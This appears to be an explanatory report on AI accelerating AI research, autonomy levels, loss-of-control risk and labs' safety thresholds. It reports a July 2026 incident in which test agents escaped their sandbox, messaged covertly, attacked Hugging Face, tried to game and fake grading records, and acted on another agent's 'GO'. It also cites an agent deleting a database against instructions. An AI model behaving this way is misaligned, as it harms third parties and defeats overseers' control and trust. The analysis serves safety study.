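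Cotra compares a tenfold increase to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would usually achieve less, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure because the third step squares it. This table repeats the second and third steps for a company where software and training compute used to contribute equally.

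| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of software progress | Increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by either the top or the bottom row, so the labour figure could be off by a factor of three in either direction even if the Cobb-Douglas assumption holds.

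Other evidence gives only loose support. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they voted with emoji, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

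Cotra's argument also bears on how severe the computing bottleneck is. If labour substituted for computing as poorly as in the last column of the earlier table, no amount of AI help could have tripled the pace of software progress. So either the bottleneck is milder than that, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Data from a second company, OpenAI, also show a bend. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to act as an assistant. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use such measurements to agree on safety limits.

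*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest that the decline should have slowed.

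AI assistance could have caused the bend, but a more ordinary possible cause is a two-year backlog of human discoveries, together with unused computing capacity. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explains the bend, the slow period before it was as unusual as the fast period after it.

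The loss measurements also have problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that early and late models divide text into different units, which may distort the comparison, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which loss does not measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and makes the same point about later training.

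This may be why broad capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. A model could then get much better at predicting text without improving as much on tasks that give it time to reason.

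### A faster pace without a self-sustaining loop

A bend in the trend shows that progress has sped up, but the loop is self-sustaining only if progress would keep accelerating without extra people and computers. A human invention can also cause a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of an earlier bend in three of four measures of progress since 2023. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

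Even if AI caused a bend, r is not necessarily above 1. If a company's research staff and computers together double its research effort every year, and r is only 0.5, its software performance doubles every two years. If AI then takes over the research, better software also adds to the workforce. The original half-doubling a year leads to another quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of one doubling a year, which is twice the earlier rate. If the company stopped adding computers, progress would slow down again.

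By the same calculation, the pace triples when r is two thirds. METR's doubling of overall progress, and even Cotra's faster software progress, could therefore come from a loop that is well below its tipping point. Such a loop would die out if the company stopped adding computers.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The public evidence does not show whether it will compound. Developers keep adding computers, so they cannot easily tell from their own records whether the feedback loop sustains itself or amplifies the effect of their spending.

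### Two thresholds from an expert workshop

In 2025, before any of these measurements, 20 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society groups met for two days to discuss AI that develops AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts broadly agreed on two thresholds.

A developer reaches the lower threshold, which concerns automation, when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity by more than laying off half its engineers and researchers would. By then, according to the workshop, the developer should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems and be able to detect agents that misuse its computers.

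AI reaches the higher threshold when agents can rapidly improve themselves or other systems, for example within a year, to the point where those systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. By then, developers should be telling their governments promptly about new dangers and should have security strong enough to stop anyone, including an AI, from stealing their software.

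Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action, and say that AI may never reach the higher one. Anthropic may already have passed the lower one. If research labour is proportional to the number of researchers, removing the AI is equivalent to laying off half the researchers when the AI has doubled research labour. Kwa's and Cotra's estimates both exceed a doubling. In early November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. Neither the estimates nor the filings imply that AI has reached the higher threshold, since people still lead most of Anthropic's research and the company uses enormous amounts of computing.

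### How the loop affects danger

Faster research adds to the danger indirectly, by bringing forward abilities such as designing weapons or overpowering people, and by leaving less time to prepare for those abilities. Suppose AI becomes able to help design a biological weapon after the third doubling in the first table, and society must have defences ready two doublings later. Society then has 27 months if r is 0.75, but less than six if r is 1.5. Clymer and colleagues write that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare.

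Faster development would also make the danger harder for outsiders to notice. Clymer and colleagues point out that government institutes were testing models only before their public release. A company might use a model internally for months, and even build a more dangerous successor with its help, before any outsider had examined either. The extra labour from AI could also strengthen defences, as Shah and colleagues hope, but only if the AI did that work honestly.

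That condition matters even if r is below 1. An AI that does most of a company's research has many chances to falsify a safety test, plant hidden goals in the data that will train its successor, or run unauthorised experiments on the company's computers. These dangers come from how much research the company has handed to AI, so they could arise even if progress is slow.

A self-sustaining loop would also make theft more serious. Today, a criminal who steals a model needs skilled researchers to improve it. Beyond the workshop's higher threshold, a stolen or escaped model could improve itself with very little help. Even if it were harmless when it left the company, it might become extremely dangerous months or years later.

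## The view that danger begins when AI works without human input

An AI that does most of a company's research is dangerous partly because people no longer check its work. Some researchers think this loss of human input matters more than how well the AI plans. They think the critical point comes when an AI can do things that nobody has chosen or approved.

### Five steps to full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides AI systems into five levels by how much of a computer program the AI controls. The researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table illustrates their levels with an invented shop that uses AI to handle complaints.

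| Level | What the AI controls | What people still control | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the text it produces | Everything the program does | It drafts a reply |
| Router | When each part of the program runs | How each part works | It sends a complaint to refunds or to repairs |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions the program carries out | It decides the size of a refund |
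| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist | It sends a refund, orders a replacement and checks that it arrived |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it can write and run new code | Nothing | It writes a program that moves money between the shop's accounts |

People give up a check at each level. With a router, they no longer decide where each complaint goes, and with tool calls they also stop deciding details such as the size of a refund. A multi-step agent also decides when to stop, so one mistake can lead to several more before anyone looks. But people still decide what the agent is able to do. It can't move money between accounts, for example, if the shop never gave it a way to do so. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can still block an agent's contact with outsiders at this level, because they control all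 the code it can use.

An agent that writes and runs its own code can give itself new functions. Mitchell and colleagues therefore think that full autonomy differs in kind from the lower levels. Developers cannot plan for everything such an agent might do, and it might find a way around its restrictions.

They define full autonomy in two ways, which makes it unclear where the line falls. Their table of levels counts any system that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, and ordinary programming assistants now do this every day. Their narrower definition requires writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that can run any program it likes inside a sealed computer meets the broad definition but not the narrow one. The narrow definition fits their argument better, but it makes the critical point depend on whether the agent can get out of the sealed computer, and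 a stronger agent might get out of one that would hold a weaker agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They concluded that it increases the risks to safety, security and privacy, and that it could either help or harm efficiency. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy, although they say that agents become more helpful at each level. Their evidence comes from product descriptions, news reports and earlier research. It gives good reasons to expect more risk at higher levels, but it doesn't measure how much risk each level adds, so it cannot show that the step to full autonomy adds the most.

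Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. The incident is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it gives little support for drawing the line at writing code. A system that decided only when to launch missiles would be a router, and it could start a nuclear war without planning anything.

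### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also describe five levels, but define them by what the user does:

- **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for advice and preferences.
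- **Approver:** the agent consults the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
- **Observer:** the user can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off, but cannot otherwise influence it.

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They can also let an agent that can use only a calculator do sums all day without supervision.

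*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) instead defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance. Developers have much less control over autonomy in this sense, because they can decide how often an agent should ask for permission but not what it could do if it stopped asking.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose mixes the two meanings. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then tries again with more and more help until it succeeds often enough. If it succeeds alone, it counts as an observer-level agent. This measures how little help the agent needs, which is an ability, rather than how much help its developers make it ask for.

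### A weak planner alone and a strong planner under supervision

Time without human input can make up for poor planning, but only when the plan is fairly short. Suppose a weak planner gets each step right 95% of the time and is left alone for a month. At 1,000 steps a day, it can attempt a 100-step plan 300 times. Each attempt has only a 0.6% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 80%, if the attempts are independent and failure has no consequences. The month barely helps with a 1,000-step plan, because each attempt has less than one chance in a billion billion of succeeding.

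An AI can cause some kinds of harm in very few steps. Stix and colleagues cite a programming agent that deleted a live database after its user had told it not to change anything. Leaving a weak planner unsupervised is therefore most dangerous when it has access to something that a single mistake could ruin.

Suppose a strong planner gets each step right 99.9% of the time, but a person must approve everything it does. It has a harmful plan of 20 steps, and the approver is equally likely to spot a problem at each step.

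| Chance of spotting a problem at each step | Chance that the whole plan gets past the approver |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 82% |

Human approval is a very good safeguard if the approver understands what the agent is doing, but it does little otherwise. It is also slow. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to check, the approver needs almost 17 hours to check them all. Feng and colleagues warn that bored users may approve actions without thinking, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get riskier actions approved. They also judge an agent that needs a simple approval before earning money to be about as risky as one that can earn it by itself.

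Their scale has another gap, because it allows the user to be an AI. An agent could need its user's approval for everything it did and still work without any human input.

If the owner dismissed an approver who spots 10% of problems, the strong planner's chance of completing its harmful plan would rise from 12% to 98%, even though its planning ability would be unchanged. Removing human input can thus increase danger suddenly, but the increase happens when people decide to remove it, not at any particular level of planning ability.

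### Vulnerability before control is lost

People may also lose control that they meant to keep. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They plotted the 12 that were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of these were strict loss of control, and the other eight were bounded. The researchers call an event a deviation if it does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure based on one that the US government has used to identify national-level events. They value human extinction at about $550 trillion.

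Stix and colleagues chose where to draw both boundaries. Their graph also has a flaw. They use the same estimate of damage for both axes, so it cannot show a severe disaster that people could end quickly, or a mild one that they could never end.

Stix and colleagues warn that people may lose control of AI so gradually that nobody can say when it happened. They argue that the danger begins earlier, when society enters a "state of vulnerability". In this state, an AI has, or could get, enough ability, resources and permission to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The idea resembles Carlsmith's global vulnerability, in which people's safety may depend on whether AIs choose to seek power. But Stix and colleagues think an ordinary malfunction could also cause a loss of control, so giving AIs safe goals would not be enough to prevent one.

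Society's vulnerability depends on both how capable AI is and what people use it for. An army that uses an AI to transcribe old documents takes much less risk than one that uses the same AI to choose targets. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to give AI more access anyway, because of the money and strategic advantage it could bring.

Stix and colleagues think that most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control. Whether that is right depends on how the risk changes over time. A steady 1% chance each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century, but if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total stays below 2%. They recommend monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans to prevent the disaster from being set off, but these would have to keep improving as AI did.

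Stix and colleagues do not specify a level of ability at which vulnerability begins. Researchers disagree about which abilities an AI would need, how much of each, and how the abilities would combine. Stix and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit an AI's tools and permissions to what its task requires.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident".

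OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. The agents were taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

The trouble had started during training in May, when agents found a way to leave each other messages in shared software, and then a way to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused a breakdown in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not realise what the messages meant. OpenAI repaired the software, which also erased the messages, and restarted the tests.

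By 8 July the agents were communicating and using the internet again. Over the next five days they broke into Hugging Face, ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI asked METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate the most active week. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that 700 of these agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents divided up the work, and one of them often handed out tasks. Together they could do much more than any one of them alone, so a test of a single agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

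OpenAI's first announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), said that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. But according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test was marked. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a way to cheat on every task. They spent the following days trying to make the automatic marking system accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get past.

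Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the intrusion to them on 20 July, after an internal alert the day before. It shut down the tests and locked away the model that had led the attack. It reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under its new rules, staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

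The agents took more autonomy than OpenAI had granted them. Feng and colleagues suggest that observer-level agents may be justified in a closed environment, where their actions cannot affect the outside world. OpenAI thought its environment was closed, but the agents were able to leave it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that they worked independently for days, which has added to a dispute about the term "long-range autonomy" in OpenAI's safety policy.

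Permission from another AI was also a poor safeguard. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's computers because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. Some other agents read the messages and refused to take part, so ability alone did not determine which agents joined the attack.

The evidence does not suggest that the agents suddenly became dangerous at some level of ability. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages became more common during a training run, and that some agents tried riskier methods as they put more effort into reasoning. Human decisions also mattered a great deal. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but was not using it on these tests, and later found that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also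 found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when run with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

Better supervision might not be enough for long. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect stronger security alone to solve the problem. In July, though, people could still switch the agents off once they knew what was happening. The incident was probably a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. It was also an example of the vulnerability they describe, because the agents had been able to get out for weeks before they attacked anyone.

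### Catastrophe with human planners

An AI may not need any autonomy to help cause a catastrophe. Someone who wanted to start a pandemic could make the plan, ask an AI for help with the hardest scientific steps, and carry out its instructions by hand. On a larger scale, government officials could decide which networks to attack and when, and use an AI for the technical work. Even if the AI was a poor planner and was given no information about the plan's purpose, the result could be mass death or the permanent rule of a small group over everyone else.

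Human input can make this kind of danger worse. Suppose a skilled criminal uses the weak planner that gets 95% of steps right, and notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes. Together they get 99.5% of steps right, which raises the chance of completing a 100-step plan from 0.6% to 61%. Keeping a human involved protects against harm only if that human wants to prevent it.

The usual reply is that human misuse is a different risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats misuse and misaligned autonomous AI as separate routes to disaster that may need different safeguards. In misuse cases, the AI may be working exactly as its makers intended, so giving it better goals or containing it more securely may not help. Controls on who can use it and ordinary police work may help more. Human plotters have to communicate, buy things and trust one another, which gives investigators a chance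 to catch them. They can also direct only so many AIs at once, a limit that doesn't apply to autonomous AIs.

This reply shows that AI working without human input brings dangers of its own, which people cannot prevent just by stopping criminals. That claim is narrower than the one critics of Mitchell and colleagues might attack. Under this narrower claim, catastrophe can still happen without autonomy, so an AI is not safe just because it always waits for instructions.

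The two risks also become harder to separate as AI gets better at planning. A criminal using an AI that plans poorly has to supply most of the strategy, correct many mistakes, and may need accomplices. A better planner reduces the skill and the number of accomplices the criminal needs, so fewer people are in a position to refuse their help or tell the police.

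## The lines developers draw in their safety policies

AI companies have to decide now which models need tighter security and closer monitoring, even though researchers don't agree on where catastrophic danger begins. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that names levels of ability, usually called capability thresholds, and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. These thresholds are all drawn lines, but a company may draw one where it expects a bend or a tipping point, so it is worth checking whether anything changes at each one.

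### From replication to AI research

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined, because it was hard to know what safeguards would suit models several generations away.

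Anthropic at first treated the ability to replicate autonomously as one of the triggers for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it turned this ability into a checkpoint, which would lead only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its list of changes that the company had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication, at the level it first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The original threshold was therefore a placeholder, and although replication may well have a tipping point, Anthropic had not located it.

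The same update added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic feared that progress might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought skill at AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate other kinds of research. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

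On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

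### The test in version 3.4

Anthropic has revised the new policy several times. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, AI can reach the threshold for automated research in either of two ways:

1. **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. **Dramatic acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

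The second route requires a doubling relative to two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such a contribution, over at least three generations of models. This makes a year less likely to look like a dramatic acceleration just because the previous one was unusually slow.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as would previously have taken two. In Anthropic's example, a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, so its effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, because two ordinary years would multiply it by nine twice. Growth of 18-fold would be only about 1.3 years' worth of progress.

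Anthropic said in April 2026 that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, contrary to what some readers of version 3.0 had thought. Doubling productivity falls far short of doubling progress, which Cotra estimates might take about ten times the research labour.

In its July revision, Anthropic considered a case in which AI makes research three times as fast as it would otherwise be, but new ideas have become so hard to find that overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It said the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admitted that this had proved difficult to define in practice.

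Anthropic is therefore looking for the point at which AI progress becomes self-sustaining, but most of its test can detect only a speed-up. AI could double the pace of progress even if r, the return on research effort, were as low as 0.5, in which case the loop would die out without more computers. Only the requirement that further acceleration seem likely points to a self-sustaining loop, and it depends on a forecast. The replacement route has no natural boundary either, since nothing special happens when an automated researcher costs five times as much as a human one.

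The policy has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which depends partly on what people let a model do. An AI reaches it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least moderate skill at acting autonomously and deceiving people. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the AI could commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. A developer could reach this threshold without training a new model, by giving an old one access to more of the developer's computers. Anthropic therefore calls the thresholds on its list capability "or usage" thresholds.

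### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can improve itself through fully automated research. One sign would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another would be a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

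OpenAI requires strong security at the High level, but at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It justifies the difference by saying that High abilities amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones could open up unprecedented routes.

That is a claim about a difference in kind, and recursive self-improvement is a reasonable candidate for one. But the fivefold figure is still a chosen number. A company moving 4.9 times as fast as in 2024 would be in almost exactly the same danger as one moving five times as fast.

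Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes its own doubling as a "potential early warning", according to long excerpts in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The most acute danger it describes is much faster progress, with effective compute growing a thousandfold to ten-billionfold in a year. The table puts both companies' figures on one scale, using the 9-fold baseline from Anthropic's example.

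| Years of ordinary progress made in one year | Growth of effective compute | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | The baseline |
| 2 | 81-fold | Anthropic's threshold |
| 3.1 | 1,000-fold | The slow end of Anthropic's most acute scenario |
| 5 | about 59,000-fold | OpenAI's Critical level |
| 10.5 | 10-billion-fold | The fast end of Anthropic's most acute scenario |

The comparison is rough, since OpenAI counts generations of models instead of effective compute, but it suggests that the two companies drew their lines for different purposes. Anthropic's line would be crossed before the scenario it fears most begins, and OpenAI's only once that scenario is under way. A company that waited for OpenAI's second sign would also have spent several months at that pace before it officially crossed the line. At five times the ordinary pace, three months would bring 15 months' worth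 of progress.

### The dispute over long-range autonomy

Long-range autonomy is the part of OpenAI's policy closest to agentic planning. The framework lists it as a research category, meaning the company studies it but has not set thresholds for it. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long enough series of actions to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

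In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against a misaligned model that its safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies.

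OpenAI's reading is a defensible account of the danger, since an AI that hacks well but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to cause a disaster by itself. But it makes for a poor safety policy, because a precaution that depends on an unmeasured condition lets the company decide afterwards whether the precaution applied. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July kept going for days, which makes long-range autonomy seem less distant. They were not running on the model released in February, so the incident does not settle who was right about that release.

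### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes steps to reduce it. Version 3.1 also lists "tracked" capability levels. The company runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches a critical level.

Two of Google DeepMind's critical levels resemble Anthropic's two routes. A model reaches the first when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a comparable cost. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", so it has more freedom than Anthropic to decide whether a given speed-up counts.

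The framework's levels for instrumental reasoning concern a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around oversight. A model reaches the first level when it can do both well enough that, without further precautions, the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches the second when monitoring what it writes, including its written reasoning, is not enough to rule this out.

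Each line marks the point where one reason for considering a model safe no longer holds. A model below the first line is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and a model between the two is safe because people can monitor it. The second line can therefore move even if the model doesn't change. If researchers built a better monitor, a model would have to be better at hiding to reach the second line. If models stopped writing their reasoning in a form people could read, a less skilled model might reach it.

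Google DeepMind does not need to claim that danger jumps at either the alert level or the critical level. That claim would fit badly with Shah and colleagues' assumption of approximate continuity. The early-warning tests also rely on continuity, because an alert helps only if a model cannot go from well below the alert level to well above the critical level between two tests.

### The zone of ambiguity

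Anthropic found even carefully defined lines hard to use. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, it wrote that preset levels of ability had turned out far more ambiguous than it anticipated (Anthropic, 2026). Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company was often in a "zone of ambiguity" where it could not tell whether they had passed them.

Its main example was biology, where Anthropic's models knew enough to pass most of the quick tests. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before one is finished.

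When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it introduced the safeguards. It activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and considers this a success of the old policy. The uncertainty was a bigger problem outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the company could show its evidence to governments and competitors and persuade them to act too. Evidence that a model might have crossed one was much less persuasive.

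In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, although exact pass marks could have made its lines sharper. Its reasons were that such tests might miss new dangers or trigger precautions too early, and that its best tests kept changing. From then on, it had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

Version 3.0 went further in the same direction. The company had come to think fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, so the new policy describes what a developer should be able to argue at each threshold. Under its recommendations for automated research, a developer should be able to show that neither a hostile government nor a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own, while allowing for the possibility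 that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

An argument can cover details that a pass mark leaves out, such as whether a model has access to anything important, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Two experts can agree on a test score and still disagree about whether an argument is strong, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good one. It thinks independent bodies or regulators should eventually judge the arguments. For now, it recommends them to the whole industry but does not promise to meet the standard if other developers don't.

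Anthropic does make a more modest promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that reaching the automated research threshold commits the company to pursue goals from a public list, whatever its competitors do. These goals include ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and a complete record of important AI development work, which AI would search for signs of misconduct by people or other AIs.

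### The models of July 2026

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models as of 15 July had not reached the threshold for automated research, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before.

Anthropic's models seemed some way from being able to replace its research staff. The company gave them problems that its staff had already solved and measured how often each model found the root cause. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview found it 54.8% of the time, and the best internal model, which Anthropic called Model 2, found it 62.8% of the time. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so these percentages understate how much of the work AI could do.

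The acceleration route was much closer to the threshold. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw a private version of the report, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa adds that Anthropic privately reported that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, although the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

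METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

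METR's two conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. They would be alarming if catastrophe began at the threshold itself. With the 9-fold baseline, a factor of 1.97 means that effective compute grows about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Unless danger jumps between those two growth rates, a company at one is about as safe as a company at the other.

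The exact figure would matter more if the company behaved very differently on either side of the threshold. The public would then have good reason to want it unrounded, and the company would have an incentive to round it down.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's view changed quickly that autumn, as Zinner traced through three versions of its investor prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models.

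The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold, but it was uncertain. The two statements can both be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's approach to autonomy has changed considerably since 2023, when its threshold concerned replication, an ability that testers could look for in a single model. By November 2026, its threshold for automated research depended partly on a prediction about the whole company.

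There is good reason to allow predictions, because a trend in test scores shows how fast research was going when the models in it were built. A company that waits for a clear trend therefore acts on old information. But predictions are much harder for outsiders to examine than observations. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them because Anthropic had redacted them.

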